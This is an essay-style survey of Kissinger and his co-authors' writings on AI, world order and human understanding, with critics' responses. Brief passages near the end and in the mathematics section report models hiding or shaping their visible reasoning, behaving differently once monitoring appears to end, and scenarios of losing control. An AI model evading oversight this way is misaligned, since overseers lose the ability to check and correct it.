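# Kissinger, Schmidt, Huttenlocher and Mundie on AI, World Order and the Human Future

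## The authors and their writings on AI, 2018 to 2024

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023), the diplomat and historian who directed much of American foreign policy in the 1970s, wrote about artificial intelligence in his last years. Four essays and two books on the subject came out under his name between 2018 and 2024. He wrote the first essay alone and the other works with co-authors: Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist; Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive; and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard.

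The authors make three main arguments. The first is that AI gives people knowledge they can use without understanding it. The second is that nobody can stop its development, so people have to decide what role to keep for themselves. The third is that the United States and China should talk about limits before they build AI into their defences. The authors argue mostly from history and statecraft, with a few technical examples, and their arguments vary with who co-wrote each piece.

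### The five authors

Kissinger taught at Harvard for two decades before serving Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state, according to his publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Henry A Kissinger*. In office he pursued détente, an easing of tension with the Soviet Union that produced the first treaties limiting the two sides' nuclear forces, and he prepared Nixon's opening to China. He won the Nobel Peace Prize but remained bitterly controversial. The lawyer Ralph Losey (2025), who reviews his last book warmly in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, still has mixed feelings about him because of the Vietnam War.

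Kissinger's interest in AI surprised many people in 2018, but his interest in new technologies went back decades. His biographer, Niall Ferguson, traces this history in the foreword to Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* (2024), the second of the two books. Kissinger first became widely known in 1957 for *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. He argued that an all-out nuclear war would leave both sides defeated, so the United States had to work out how to fight a limited one. The strategist Thomas Schelling and others doubted that anyone could keep such a war limited, and Kissinger later backed away from the idea. In January 1968 he wrote a paper on how computers might help officials who had more information than they could handle. After his first year in the White House he tried to get such a computer for his own use, but the CIA turned him down.

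Kissinger also saw the early response to nuclear weapons as a model for responding to AI. In an interview for TIME's *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade* (2021), he recalled that professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech used to meet on Saturday afternoons to discuss the bomb, and that arms control came out of those meetings. He wanted similar small groups for AI.

Schmidt brought the industry's view and, later, the government's. After running Google, he led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) that the commission's report ran to 756 pages and that the annual defence act had adopted about half of its recommendations. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Is Real?* (2021), he and Kissinger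 had met in 2008, when Kissinger visited Google and was worried that the company threatened civilization. Kissinger told TIME that he did not want one company to supply the public's information and adjust it to what the public wanted to hear, and that the visit did not remove this fear.

Huttenlocher founded Cornell Tech, a graduate campus in New York, and then became the first dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing. He was the group's technical specialist. Mundie, who joined only for *Genesis*, had been Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer. Allison, best known for a classic study of the Cuban missile crisis, wrote one essay with Kissinger. Allison (2024) later recommended the essay as a starting point for anyone looking to nuclear history for guidance on AI.

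### The talk about Go

Kissinger became interested in AI by accident. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), he writes that he nearly skipped the AI session at a conference on transatlantic issues, but stayed when he heard the speaker describing a program that would soon challenge the world's best players of Go, a board game more complex than chess. He told the story differently at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that he was trying to leave the lecture when Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in.

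Accounts differ on the year of the lecture. TIME places it at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a private annual conference of European and North American politicians, executives and academics, and Bove (2023) repeats TIME's date in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*. In his own essay, published in June 2018, Kissinger wrote "three years ago", which would make it 2015.

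The press date of 2016 is very probably a year late. DW reported that the organizers of the 2015 Bilderberg meeting, in Austria, listed artificial intelligence among the topics. For the 2016 meeting, in Dresden, the Bilderberg Meetings announcement listed "technological innovation" but not artificial intelligence. Kissinger, Schmidt and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, attended both meetings, so attendance does not settle the date. The participant lists appear in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015) and Dykes's *The List — Bilderberg 2016* (2016), and The Local also reported Schmidt's presence in 2015. The Go matches are stronger evidence. Kissinger remembered a program that had yet to face the champions, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months before the Dresden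 meeting.

After the talk, Kissinger began holding informal discussions. He told TIME that Schmidt organized seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks, and that eventually the two of them met Huttenlocher every Sunday afternoon for a year to write a book.

### Machine learning, self-play and AlphaZero

Machine learning builds a program by adjusting it automatically using data or practice, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rules that the computer follows. The program contains a large set of numbers that determine its output. A training procedure measures how good each output is and shifts the numbers slightly so that the next one tends to be better. After millions of rounds, the program may be very good at its task, but its skill is stored in the numbers, so people can't look up a written rule to see why it gave one answer rather than another.

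Self-play is a form of this training in which a program improves by playing a game against itself, without human examples. The program learns from whether each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Kissinger says the Go program learned this way from the rules alone, but that is not quite right for the version that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind first trained that version on records of human games and only then had it play itself.

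The description does fit AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 and which became these authors' favourite example. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess. For any position, its network estimated which moves were worth considering and which side was likely to win. A search procedure used those estimates to look ahead and choose a move. Training then adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the moves the search had rated highest and the actual result of the game. The first games were close to random. Within hours the program was stronger than the best existing chess software, and it played moves that grandmasters found counterintuitive or thought were mistakes.

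Kissinger wrote that a chess program had reached in a few hours a level of skill that took people 1,500 years to attain. The example is impressive, but a program can grade its own play in chess because the game has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. Few of the questions that occupy a statesman have fixed rules or a result that everyone accepts.

### Six texts

Kissinger published *How the Enlightenment Ends* in The Atlantic at the age of 95. Kissinger and his co-authors use "the Enlightenment" to mean the period since the printing press in which tested, teachable human reason replaced faith as the main way of explaining the world. Historians usually use the term for a shorter period, the intellectual movement of the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

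Kissinger believed that this age of reason had also shaped the present world order. In *World Order* (2014), he defined a world order as a shared idea of how states should deal with one another and how power should be distributed among them. Such an order needs rules that most states accept. It also needs a balance of power, in which no state can dominate the rest, to restrain states that break the rules. He therefore thought that a change in how people reason would eventually affect international politics.

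Kissinger wrote the 2018 essay alone, as a warning about AI. He admits his "lack of technical competence" and wonders whether human history might go the way of the Incas, faced with a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He fears that AI will produce unintended results, change how people think, and reach conclusions it cannot explain. As modest remedies, he suggests that developers ask themselves philosophical questions and that the president consider appointing a commission of eminent thinkers.

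A year later, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher took a different tone in *The Metamorphosis* (2019), published in The Atlantic. They opened by calling the AI revolution "unstoppable" and asked how people should live with it. The article added two subjects that Kissinger had barely discussed, military strategy and daily life with digital assistants, and practical ideas such as "auditing" AI systems and requiring human involvement in reading X-rays. The three also said they differed in how optimistic they were.

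In 2018 Kissinger wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives". In *The Metamorphosis*, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher deny that it has any "independently developed intent or goals" and object to describing it in human terms. The two technologists, or at least Huttenlocher, had probably corrected him.

Their book, *The Age of AI*, followed in November 2021. It extended the argument to social media platforms, language models, autonomous weapons and the upbringing of children. It also introduced halicin, which joined AlphaZero as one of their standard examples. Halicin is an antibiotic that MIT researchers found by having a program search a vast number of chemical compounds. Kissinger had accepted AI by then, but he told TIME "I remain worried" in an interview. He said that AI "cannot be eliminated" and that he did not know whether the world would be better off without it.

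Kissinger grew more worried about AI. At a forum in November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, he called himself "obsessed" with limiting its destructive uses, as Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. Around this time Schmidt was introducing him to the heads of AI laboratories. Losey retells a story of Schmidt's in which Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic invited Kissinger to put a request to one of its models, and Kissinger asked it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly. Schmidt believed the detailed reply made Kissinger fully grasp the technology's power for the first time.

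In February 2023 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, who had written *The Age of AI* together, discussed ChatGPT in a Wall Street Journal essay, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*. The essay added a plain account of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore write whole articles. It also included their clearest statement that AI opens a gap between what people know and what they understand. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, it produced one real title, with the wrong date, and invented the rest.

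In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in October 2023, Kissinger and Allison drew lessons from the nuclear age and called for direct talks between Presidents Biden and Xi. They also returned to the prospect of machines setting their own objectives. They noted that some experts expected this to begin within five years, and they wanted restraints in place before it did.

Kissinger died on 29 November 2023, less than seven weeks after that essay appeared. According to Losey, Schmidt has said that Kissinger finished the last chapter of *Genesis* in the week before his death. In a memorial note in the book, Mundie and Schmidt write that they completed the project on his behalf and at his request. The title page of *Genesis*, published in November 2024, also credits Eleanor Runde as a contributor, and readers cannot tell for certain which sentences are Kissinger's.

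*Genesis* added superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The authors imagine countries racing to build the first one, each afraid of what a rival would do with it. In his foreword, Ferguson picks out six scenarios from the book and finds none attractive. In one, the competitors lose control of what they have made. In another, one winner dominates everyone else. In a third, the companies that own AI gain total power.

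Yet this is also the most hopeful of the six texts. The authors expect AI could create a new baseline of wealth, and in passages that Losey quotes, they argue that only AI can manage some of the risks of AI. Ferguson credits the optimism to the two technologists and the warnings to Kissinger. He is Kissinger's biographer and admirer, so he may divide their views too neatly, but his account is consistent with Kissinger's interviews and with what Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher said about themselves in 2019.

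### Reviews

Most reviewers were unenthusiastic about the books. Joseph Nye, the Harvard scholar of international relations, called *The Age of AI* "fascinating" in Project Syndicate, but Publishers Weekly's review, *The Age of A.I* (2021), called it a "stolid and unimaginative primer" that kept returning to AlphaZero and halicin. Kevin Roose of The New York Times was bored by the book and had a language model write part of his review, which Picciano (2021) reprinted with approval in *New Book*. Roose thought the book shallow in places and its recommendations "puzzlingly vague". He also questioned the authors' standing, because Kissinger had sat on the board of Theranos, the failed blood-testing company, and Schmidt was by then seeking military contracts for big technology companies. He praised them, however, for avoiding "A.I. fatalism", the belief that people are powerless to change AI's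 course. The reception of *Genesis* was little better. The kindest trade review, Kirkus Reviews' *Genesis* (2024), credited the book with "astute if often oddball insights". Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2024) called it "warmed-over" and short of evidence, and Library Journal's *Genesis* likewise found no persuasive support for its picture of AI as an unstoppable force.

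## Knowledge without explanation: the argument that AI ends the Enlightenment

Kissinger's 2018 title, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, promises more than he argued at the time. He warned that AI might reach conclusions it could not explain, but he did not spell out why that would end an age of reason. He, Schmidt and Huttenlocher supplied most of the missing steps five years later in The Wall Street Journal. Taken together, the two essays give this argument:

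1. People trusted Enlightenment science because they could test each step and teach it to others.
2. AI systems produce results by steps that nobody can follow, including the people who built them.
3. People will rely on the results anyway, because they are useful and sound authoritative.
4. Human knowledge will therefore grow while human understanding does not, and people will go back to accepting things on authority, without reasons.

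Researchers call such systems opaque because people can use or check the results but cannot say how the system reached them. Roger Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, put the conclusion more starkly than Kissinger and his co-authors did. In Berkowitz's reading, knowledge once again becomes something beyond human reach, but it now belongs to an inhuman intelligence instead of God.

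The argument oversimplifies history. Newton's law of gravity predicted the motions of the planets, but he declined to guess what caused gravity. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. People have often used things before they understood them, so the argument holds only if AI makes the gap between knowledge and understanding wider or harder to close. The authors partly concede that the gap can close, since they write of trying to "catch our understanding up to our knowledge".

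### Three worries in 2018, and three more in 2023

Kissinger's first worry was that AI would do things nobody intended, because it lacks the context people bring to an instruction. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to chat like a 19-year-old girl but soon produced racist and sexist messages. Kissinger thought the program could not work out what "friendly" language was. A simpler explanation is that users deliberately fed Tay abuse and it learned to repeat it. Microsoft shut it down within a day. Still, he was describing a real problem, now called alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. It would remain even if people could follow every step an AI took.

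Kissinger also worried that AI would change how people think. AlphaGo had beaten the champions with moves that no human had conceived, and he asked whether such moves were beyond the human brain or people could now learn them. He thought the program had already made the game poorer, because people played Go partly to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life, while the program's only purpose was to win. For humans, he wrote, "the games are not only about winning; they are about thinking". He feared that people would lose the capacity to think, either by imitating the machine's methods or by simply accepting its results.

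Only his third worry, about unexplained conclusions, really supports the title. Kissinger imagined a driverless car that has to choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child. If it could talk, he wrote, it might truthfully answer "I don't know" or "You would not understand". This isn't a very good example, because people disagree about the right choice too, and a human driver with half a second to decide could hardly explain it afterwards. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher gave a better one in The Atlantic in 2019. When impatient human drivers edged forward at a red light, some driverless cars did the same, although nothing in their driving rules told them to.

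In 2023 the three authors added predictions about the people who use AI. They expected more "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement, and thought fluent text would make it worse. They asked when doctors would stop feeling comfortable questioning the software that reads their scans. They thought critical thinking, writing and design skills might fade, and that future leaders might no longer be able to tell their own intuitions from what they had absorbed mechanically. They also feared that a machine that seemed all-knowing could revive "mystic religiosity", and compared obedience to it with the mass ideologies of the twentieth century.

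The authors offered little evidence for these predictions, and their own experience with ChatGPT is mixed evidence. They caught it inventing references, so at least some users check its answers. But they knew Kissinger's publications well, and most people who ask a model a question don't already know the answer.

### Two claims the argument can do without

In 2018 Kissinger claimed that AI sets its own objectives. He and his co-authors contradicted this a year later, and it already conflicted with his own remark that a Go program has only one purpose. The program's builders choose that purpose, and the program works out the smaller aims along the way, such as winning a particular piece or controlling part of the board. It can therefore surprise its builders without choosing its own purpose, and the argument about knowledge requires only that it can surprise them.

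The 2023 essay makes the stranger claim that if machines' observations also fix reality, fast machines will speed up the evolution of reality itself. Its premise is that, according to quantum theory, "observation creates reality" and nothing can be said to exist before a measurement.

This is a mistake. In quantum physics, a measurement is a physical interaction, for instance between a particle and a detector, and it makes no difference whether a person or a computer reads the result. Physicists disagree about what happens in a measurement, and on several of the main interpretations observation doesn't create anything. Even on the interpretation the authors seem to have in mind, the observer cannot choose the outcome. Very frequent measurement can stop a quantum system from changing, which is the opposite of what they predict. A language model that summarizes documents also isn't performing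 this kind of measurement. The authors may have meant that machines will change what people believe and how they act, but that claim doesn't depend on quantum physics.

### What people learned from AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Kissinger's question about whether people could learn AlphaGo's moves now has a fairly good answer. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move they used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to estimate the player's chance of winning. They compared this with the chance of winning after the move KataGo itself would have chosen:

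quality of a move = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

The quality of human Go play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a move that began a new sequence was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than a familiar move. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by about 1.11 points and familiar ones by about 0.60.

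These gains are small for a single move, but they add up over a game. KataGo's evaluations are a reasonable standard for good play because it beats everybody, even though it is an AI and the players may only have come to favour moves that AI programs rate highly.

It matters more whether the players had simply memorized the machine's moves, since that would be the imitation Kissinger feared. Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Play also got better between moves 21 and 50, where memorized openings are of little use because 99 percent of games have left every sequence in the records by move 21. Players even responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

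The researchers don't claim to have proved that AI caused this, but its timing, after 66 years with little change, makes most other explanations hard to believe. Lee Sedol said his match against AlphaGo had made him "realize that I must study Go more", which is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's view that the machine had reduced the game to winning.

Playing better is not the same as being able to explain why a move is good, and a chess experiment comes closer to testing that. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from the program and teach them to four grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that were stronger along the line of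 play AlphaZero preferred than along lines it considered and rejected. In symbols, they looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers in the preferred line and the rejected line.

The researchers kept a pattern only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests. Many of the others were probably ideas that players already knew, or tricks that worked in only one position.

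The grandmasters tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. One went from none out of 12 to five, while another barely improved. As a group, they did better on eight of the 13 ideas, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues had only four players and no comparison group, and they admit that the grandmasters may have improved simply because they started looking for stranger moves. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

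In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakened the black king, so White could later give up its queen and come out ahead. The researchers could explain the bishop's detour, but they had much more trouble saying what this puzzle had in common with the others that AlphaZero's network grouped with it. The grandmasters therefore learned from examples, without a stated rule.

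Other studies also find that such programs are partly intelligible. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human concepts inside the network, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that contribute most to its strength. The claim that nobody can follow the steps is therefore too strong, though people seem to understand the most important parts least.

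### How halicin works

Chess and Go are favourable cases because a program can grade its own games. The computer analyst Jonathan Bartlett noted in Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* that in other fields people have to test the results. People did test the results for halicin, the authors' medical example.

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues tested 2,335 compounds in the laboratory to see which ones stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They used the results to train a neural network to predict from a compound's structure whether it would stop the growth, then applied the network to 6,111 compounds that other researchers had studied as treatments for human diseases. Of the 99 compounds the network ranked highest, 51 worked in laboratory tests, compared with two of the 63 it ranked lowest.

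Halicin came 89th in the ranking. The researchers picked it out of the 51 because it looked unlike the drugs in the training data, had low predicted toxicity and was still at an early stage of development. Chemists already knew it as a possible diabetes drug, and the program found a new use for it.

The network's output did not show how halicin kills bacteria, so the researchers investigated this with ordinary experiments. They tried to breed resistant *E. coli* and after 30 days had none. They then measured which genes the bacteria switched on and off, varied the acidity of their surroundings, and used a fluorescent dye to follow changes in electrical charge across the cell membrane. The results suggested that halicin destroys the difference in acidity between the inside and outside of the cell, which bacteria need to produce energy, and that it probably binds iron first. The researchers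 reported these findings in the same paper as the discovery.

Later work identified some of halicin's limits. *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* (2024) reported that another bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, became resistant after 90 days of low doses, and that stopping it then took eight times as much of the drug. El Belghiti, Hammani and colleagues (2025), in *Halicin*, found that the drug had no effect on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections, and noted that halicin's behaviour in the human body remains poorly understood.

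Halicin is thus weak evidence for a lasting gap between knowledge and understanding. People still can't say exactly why the network gave it a high score, but they can test whether it kills bacteria and investigate how. A doctor needs to know how the drug works far more than how the network found it.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test because its purpose is to give reasons. Researchers now often check AI proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step. A proof can therefore be completely testable before anyone understands it well enough to teach it, although Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had treated "testable" and "teachable" as a pair.

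In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding, and that AI companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Their argument is very close to Kissinger's remark that games are about thinking.

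So far, though, human understanding has followed quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The next month an AI system proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

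These were famous problems, so experts had good reason to set aside other work and read the proofs. Nobody will give the same attention to thousands of minor results, and the gap the authors describe seems more likely to appear among those.

The best recent evidence for their view concerns how AI systems reason. Many models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer, and for a while people could follow those steps. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

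How a model reached its answer hardly matters for a mathematical proof, which anyone can check, but it matters a great deal for advice that nobody can check separately. A foreign minister who asks a model whether a rival is bluffing has nothing like a Lean proof or a laboratory test to verify the answer. The authors' argument is strongest for such questions, although they illustrated it mainly with games and a drug.

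### Objections from philosophy

*The Case Against the Case Against AI*, a review in Quillette, argues that the authors mistook arithmetic for intelligence. It describes machine-learning systems as sophisticated counting machines that extrapolate from past data, like Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning until the farmer kills it. The reviewer argues that these systems can improve existing science and technology but never conceive anything truly new.

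Mathematical results in 2026 have made that last claim out of date. Kissinger had already largely accepted the point about counting, writing in 2018 that what machines do is not thinking but "unprecedented memorization and computation". His argument requires only that machines produce useful results that people can't explain, whether or not they think. The turkey example supports his argument, because it is unwise to obey a system without question if it fails without warning in unfamiliar conditions. The reviewer's own example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who averted a nuclear war by overriding a machine's recommendation with his own judgement.

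The philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) argued in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* that the Enlightenment has not ended. In his view, modern technology embodies its faith in universal reason and has carried it around the world, so AI continues the Enlightenment. He also thought Kissinger had overlooked the politics of the Enlightenment. It was a political movement as well as an intellectual one, and European powers used ships and weapons to spread its values along with their empires. Kissinger called for a new guiding philosophy but didn't say whose it should be. Hui proposes that different cultures develop technology in different directions instead of racing along a single path.

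Hui is right that Kissinger's account of the Enlightenment oddly leaves out much of its politics. But the habit of asking for reasons, which Kissinger wanted to save, can decline even as calculation spreads everywhere. Hui comes close to conceding this when he writes that technology has "ended or accomplished" the Enlightenment and now needs a new philosophy. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also addressed some of the missing politics in 2023, when they warned that power would concentrate among the few who control the best machines.

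In "Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021), Marc Rotenberg admired Kissinger's 2018 essay but thought *The Age of AI* had dropped its warning in favour of a belief that AI's advance is inevitable. *The Age of AI* draws on Kant's view that human knowledge has limits, and suggests that this view can prepare people for machines that know things we can't perceive. Rotenberg replied that Kant also wrote "Dare to know!" and warned against guardians who do other people's thinking for them. He feared a new "AI priesthood" whose predictions people would have to accept on faith. He contrasted AI, which he said favours the powerful, with Galileo's telescope, which challenged the authorities of its day.

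The authors gave their best reply two years later, when they asked whether people could learn "to challenge rather than obey" and wanted schools and professions to train them to question AI's answers. By then they agreed with Rotenberg about the danger, but they still trusted cultural norms more than legal enforcement, while he wanted laws requiring transparency.

Their argument also leaves out the laziness and cowardice that Kant's essay blamed for people's dependence on guardians. His examples of guardians were a book that understands things for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me and a doctor who decides what I eat. People depended on the book even though anyone could follow its reasoning, and they can depend on a machine that explains every step for the same reasons.

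## Whether AI can be halted, and what role people keep

People who dislike the prospect of depending on machines might try to stop anyone from building them. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ruled this out in 2019. They wrote in The Atlantic that an attempt to halt AI would only hand the future to people with more courage about their own inventions, and they repeated this almost word for word in *The Age of AI* two years later. Their reasoning has three steps:

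1. AI is useful, so a company or an official who sees a rival gain from it has little reason to refuse it.
2. States compete, and each fears what another could do with AI.
3. Anyone who stops therefore falls behind, and AI goes on developing without them.

In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ask what company would pass up an advantage its rival already has. They conclude that even desirable limits on AI will have to cover a whole society or several countries. In 2023 they added in *The Wall Street Journal* that some professions might prefer to rely on human minds alone, but that this would take unprecedented self-denial.

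These steps show that a competitor that stopped alone would fall behind, but not that AI can't be stopped, because no competitor would fall behind if all of them stopped. The claim that AI is "unstoppable" also requires showing that rival powers will never hold back together. Kissinger and Allison tried to supply that part of the argument in 2023.

### The biological weapons test

Kissinger and Allison claimed that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They noted that even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, despite American promises to protect them. They therefore expected three current proposals to fail: Elon Musk's six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's plan for a global governing body. They said each proposal repeated a failed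 idea from the nuclear age and would require leading states to give up some sovereignty.

The comparison is loose, because a six-month pause would require much less of a country than the American plan of 1946, under which a United Nations authority would have owned all atomic weapons. Kissinger and Allison themselves recommend an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is fairly close to what Marcus wanted.

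Kissinger helped bring about a possible counterexample, President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969. As national security adviser, he ordered the review that led to the decision and signed the directive that put it into effect. The United States already had a working arsenal, but it destroyed its stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

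American officials had reasons for giving up biological weapons that don't carry over easily to AI. They doubted that the weapons would be much use in battle, since their effects depend on the weather and take days to appear. Nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so American research might have shown poorer countries how to kill on a large scale. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, similarly says that the later international ban was easier to agree on because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons.

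The historical claim therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that great powers don't give up a technology they think they need and can't replace. That is believable but close to a truism, and the question becomes whether governments think they need AI. At present they plainly do, because AI has commercial and military uses that anthrax never had.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet government secretly went on to build an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia's president admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

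This is good evidence that a rival may cheat, but it does little to show that a country that stops will be overtaken by its rivals. The United States never restarted its own programme, and the Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from violating the treaty. Trager thinks the ban probably still reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs, since hardly any government will now claim to have them and scientists can't admit to working on them. Cheating on an AI ban could bring a much larger advantage, because a country that secretly continued might end up with a stronger economy as well as a stronger army.

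### Limiting AI, working with it or deferring to it

*The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021) argues that people still have choices to make: "The advancement of AI is inevitable, but its ultimate destination is not." It recommends a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it.

*The Age of AI* says people must choose, task by task, whether to constrain AI, work with it as a partner or defer to it. It asks, for instance, whether an AI copilot should give way to the human pilot in an in-flight emergency, or the human to the AI, but doesn't answer. The book calls for developers to show that a system is reliable before anyone may use it, much as societies license professionals, and for societies to decide when people must be told that they are dealing with a machine.

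People may also refuse AI altogether, as the Amish refuse much modern technology. The authors expect this to be lonely and perhaps impossible, because governments and manufacturers will build AI into everything. They add that once AI does a task better than people, not using it may seem "perverse or even negligent".

If that is right, the freedom to limit AI shrinks every time AI improves. Kissinger and colleagues give one reason for limits that would still hold as AI improves. People find meaning in acting for themselves and in being able to explain what happens to them, so an AI's decision about a loan or a job can leave them feeling powerless even when it is accurate. This observation could support a theory of what to reserve for people, but they don't develop one.

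Rotenberg, in Issues in Science and Technology, called this argument technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society must follow. He noted that the authors bias the choice by saying the future belongs to the courageous, since most readers will side with courage. He also thought the authors favored having people adapt to AI. Many governments had decided instead that AI should adapt to people, he wrote, citing the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019 and the AI ethics recommendation that UNESCO endorsed in 2021.

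Rotenberg is sometimes unfair to the book. He says the authors want people to accept being refused credit without explanation, but they call such decisions "Kafkaesque". He treats their remark that bias affects all of society as an excuse, and leaves out the rest of the sentence, where they say bias deserves a serious response everywhere. He also claims they side with the machines, but the sentence he cites is about reconciling AI's effects with a society's values, which could just as well mean changing AI.

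Rotenberg's objection to licensing is much better. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it, and he expected that a capable AI system could do something similar. Schmidt himself later reported research in which models behaved differently once monitoring appeared to have ended.

### Who gains if AI is inevitable

In The American Prospect (2021), the technology scholars Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman rejected the premise that AI is inevitable. They argued that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher keep repeating it because the public has begun to see that it has a choice. Campaigners had already won battles against harmful uses of AI, and American regulators were becoming more willing to act against the largest technology firms. Those firms had promised investors growth that depended on AI being everywhere. Whittaker and Suchman also thought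 that recent progress owed less to new algorithms than to the data and computing power that a few companies had accumulated.

In their view, the authors helped these companies by treating the companies' computing power as vital national infrastructure, proposing public spending that would enrich them, and presenting them as too important to regulate or break up. Schmidt's commission had recently asked for $40 billion in federal investment in AI.

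Whittaker and Suchman pointed out that most of the book's examples come from Google or companies it owns, including AlphaZero, Google Translate and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Microsoft example is Tay, a chatbot that turned racist, and the Facebook example is faulty content moderation. They found nothing in the book about police using AI to track protesters, the software Uber and Amazon use to control their workers, or the energy that large AI systems consume. The history also seemed evasive to them, because the book uses the Dutch East India Company to illustrate how networks grow without mentioning its part in the slave trade.

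The complaint about Google is fair, though two of the book's three leading examples, halicin and the language model GPT-3, came from elsewhere. Halicin came from Huttenlocher's own university. The omissions also matter, because a reader who never hears about warehouse workers or electricity bills will more easily think of AI as something that just happens.

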